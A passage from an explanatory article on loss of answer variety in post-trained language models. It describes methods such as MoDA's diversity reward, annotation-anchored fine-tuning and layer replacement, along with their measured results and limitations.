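3. The algorithm calculates a minimum score, τ, from five answers that the original model gave to the same request: τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean), where α sets how demanding the minimum is.
4. Each answer that reaches τ earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar other answer: dᵢ = min (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))/2, over all j ≠ i. An answer below τ earns no bonus.
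5. The algorithm adds a reward for quality and subtracts penalties for excessive length, switching language or mentioning the role. GRPO then makes the answers with above-average totals more likely.

The bonus depends on each answer's distance from the nearest other answer. If five answers compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, only the thief answer gets a large bonus. With average distance, the five river answers would also get some bonus for differing from the thief answer.

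The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts. On new Infinity-Chat requests, with reasoning turned off, MoDA raised the average distance between embeddings from 0.132 to 0.482, while DivPO reached 0.274. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original model named 18 different shades and the MoDA model named 40.

The embedding scores probably overstate MoDA's diversity, because training rewarded it for embedding distance. A separate classifier, which judges whether two answers differ, gave a smaller increase, from 0.400 to 0.472. With reasoning turned on, the average distance reached 0.909, roughly what Jiang and colleagues' embedding model gave for answers to unrelated requests. Quality on NoveltyBench also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39, so some of those answers may have had little to do with the prompt.

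A remedy can also introduce new repetition. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six MoDA roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

The most informative result about the cause is that training for quality alone reduced variety, as the theory of the objective predicts. A version trained with the same roles but rewarded only for quality gave less varied answers than the original model did with the roles in its prompt. A version rewarded only for diversity gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

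MoDA needs a reward model and six answers to every training prompt. It also helped little on a task that asks for ideas for future scientific papers, where the average distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. The model is meant to give its usual single answer when the prompt doesn't assign a role, so an application has to supply roles to get variety.

### Separating the subject from the writing

Rewards can't explain what happens during supervised fine-tuning, which has none. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested whether the examples themselves narrow a model's answers. They divide the probability of a story into a choice of content, z, and the writing that follows from it:

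P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), summed over all z

Ordinary SFT changes both Q and R. If many of the example stories are about lighthouse keepers, the model learns both to write a good answer and to write about lighthouse keepers. Annotation-anchored training aims to change Q and leave R as it was in the base model.

The method starts in pre-training. Another language model adds short tags before each section of a document, such as "family relationships" for the topic and "departure" for the action, and the new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During SFT, each example answer also has tags in front of it, but the training loss covers only the answer:

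Loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer

The model learns to follow the tags without learning which tags are common in the fine-tuning examples. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags and then a story to match, and the software removes the tags. In one sample, the tags included a person called Mir Hussein, who then appeared in the story.

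A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of these labels, a measure of variety, for three model sizes.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, no tags at the end | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
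| Share of the loss avoided with tags | 73% | 56% | 85% |

Springer and colleagues highlight the 85%, the best of the three results. The row without tags is just as important, because the same weights produced varied stories when the model chose tags first and narrow ones when it didn't.

In their most direct test of the cause, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 synthetic stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, models wrote less varied stories when the examples covered fewer topics. The number of topics affected annotation-anchored models much less. Because the researchers varied the training data directly, this test gives stronger evidence that narrow examples lead to narrow stories than a comparison of checkpoints does. It doesn't show how narrow the examples used to train commercial chatbots are.

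The method is expensive to adopt because developers have to tag the pre-training data and train a new base model. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point and a half of ordinary SFT, but the largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters and had no preference training. Springer and colleagues say that post-training alone can't achieve the effect, but their 1B model scored 7.06 without tags in pre-training, achieving about 40% of the full method's improvement over ordinary SFT.

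Two other methods suggest that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes training on tasks with many valid answers. The resulting models usually matched base models at adapting to examples in a prompt, and they had the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons. For *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 12 models to draw numbers from mathematical distributions. Most of the models then scored higher on NoveltyBench, whose score combines variety and quality. This training contained no story ideas, so the models probably already had them and became better at spreading their choices among them.

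### What the weights can still produce

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that changes at inference, when the model is answering, can't repair it on their own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned models keep much of their variety and that a prompt can bring it out. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because post-training changes the weights so that one answer dominates in response to a single plain request, but a different prompt can still get other answers from the same weights.

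Prompting doesn't recover all of the lost variety, however. Springer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models to brainstorm first, or to write several stories in one conversation. Both approaches gave more varied stories than a plain request, but less varied ones than the base models wrote. The researchers didn't ask the models for probabilities, so this isn't a direct test of verbalized sampling.

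*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested the weights more directly by replacing some layers of finished models with the corresponding layers from their base models. This increased the variety of correct answers in three model families, and the advantage remained when every model used verbalized sampling. Some of the loss of variety therefore depends on how post-training changed the weights, and the gains from prompting and from repairing the weights can add together.

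In the Tülu experiment, verbalized sampling left 44% of the lost variety unrecovered. The missing stories could be ones the model can no longer write, ones this prompt doesn't bring out, or bad ones nobody would want back. To test whether the model can still write the good ones, researchers could collect good stories that only the base model produces and give the finished model a one-line summary of each. If it wrote them well, that would suggest it can still use those ideas but no longer tends to choose them.

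Some new methods are designed to make variety available on demand. MoDA does this with roles, and *PRISM* (2026) describes training a model to respond to a control over how varied its samples are. In maths and coding, the attempts of a model trained with this control stayed varied during later reinforcement learning, while a model that started from ordinary SFT collapsed.

No company is publicly known to use any of these training methods in a released chatbot. Several of Springer's co-authors work at Apple, and Springer did part of the research as an intern there, but their paper doesn't mention a product. Companies publish little about their post-training, so they could be using similar methods without saying so. Anyone can use verbalized sampling without waiting for a company to adopt it, because it only requires typing a prompt.
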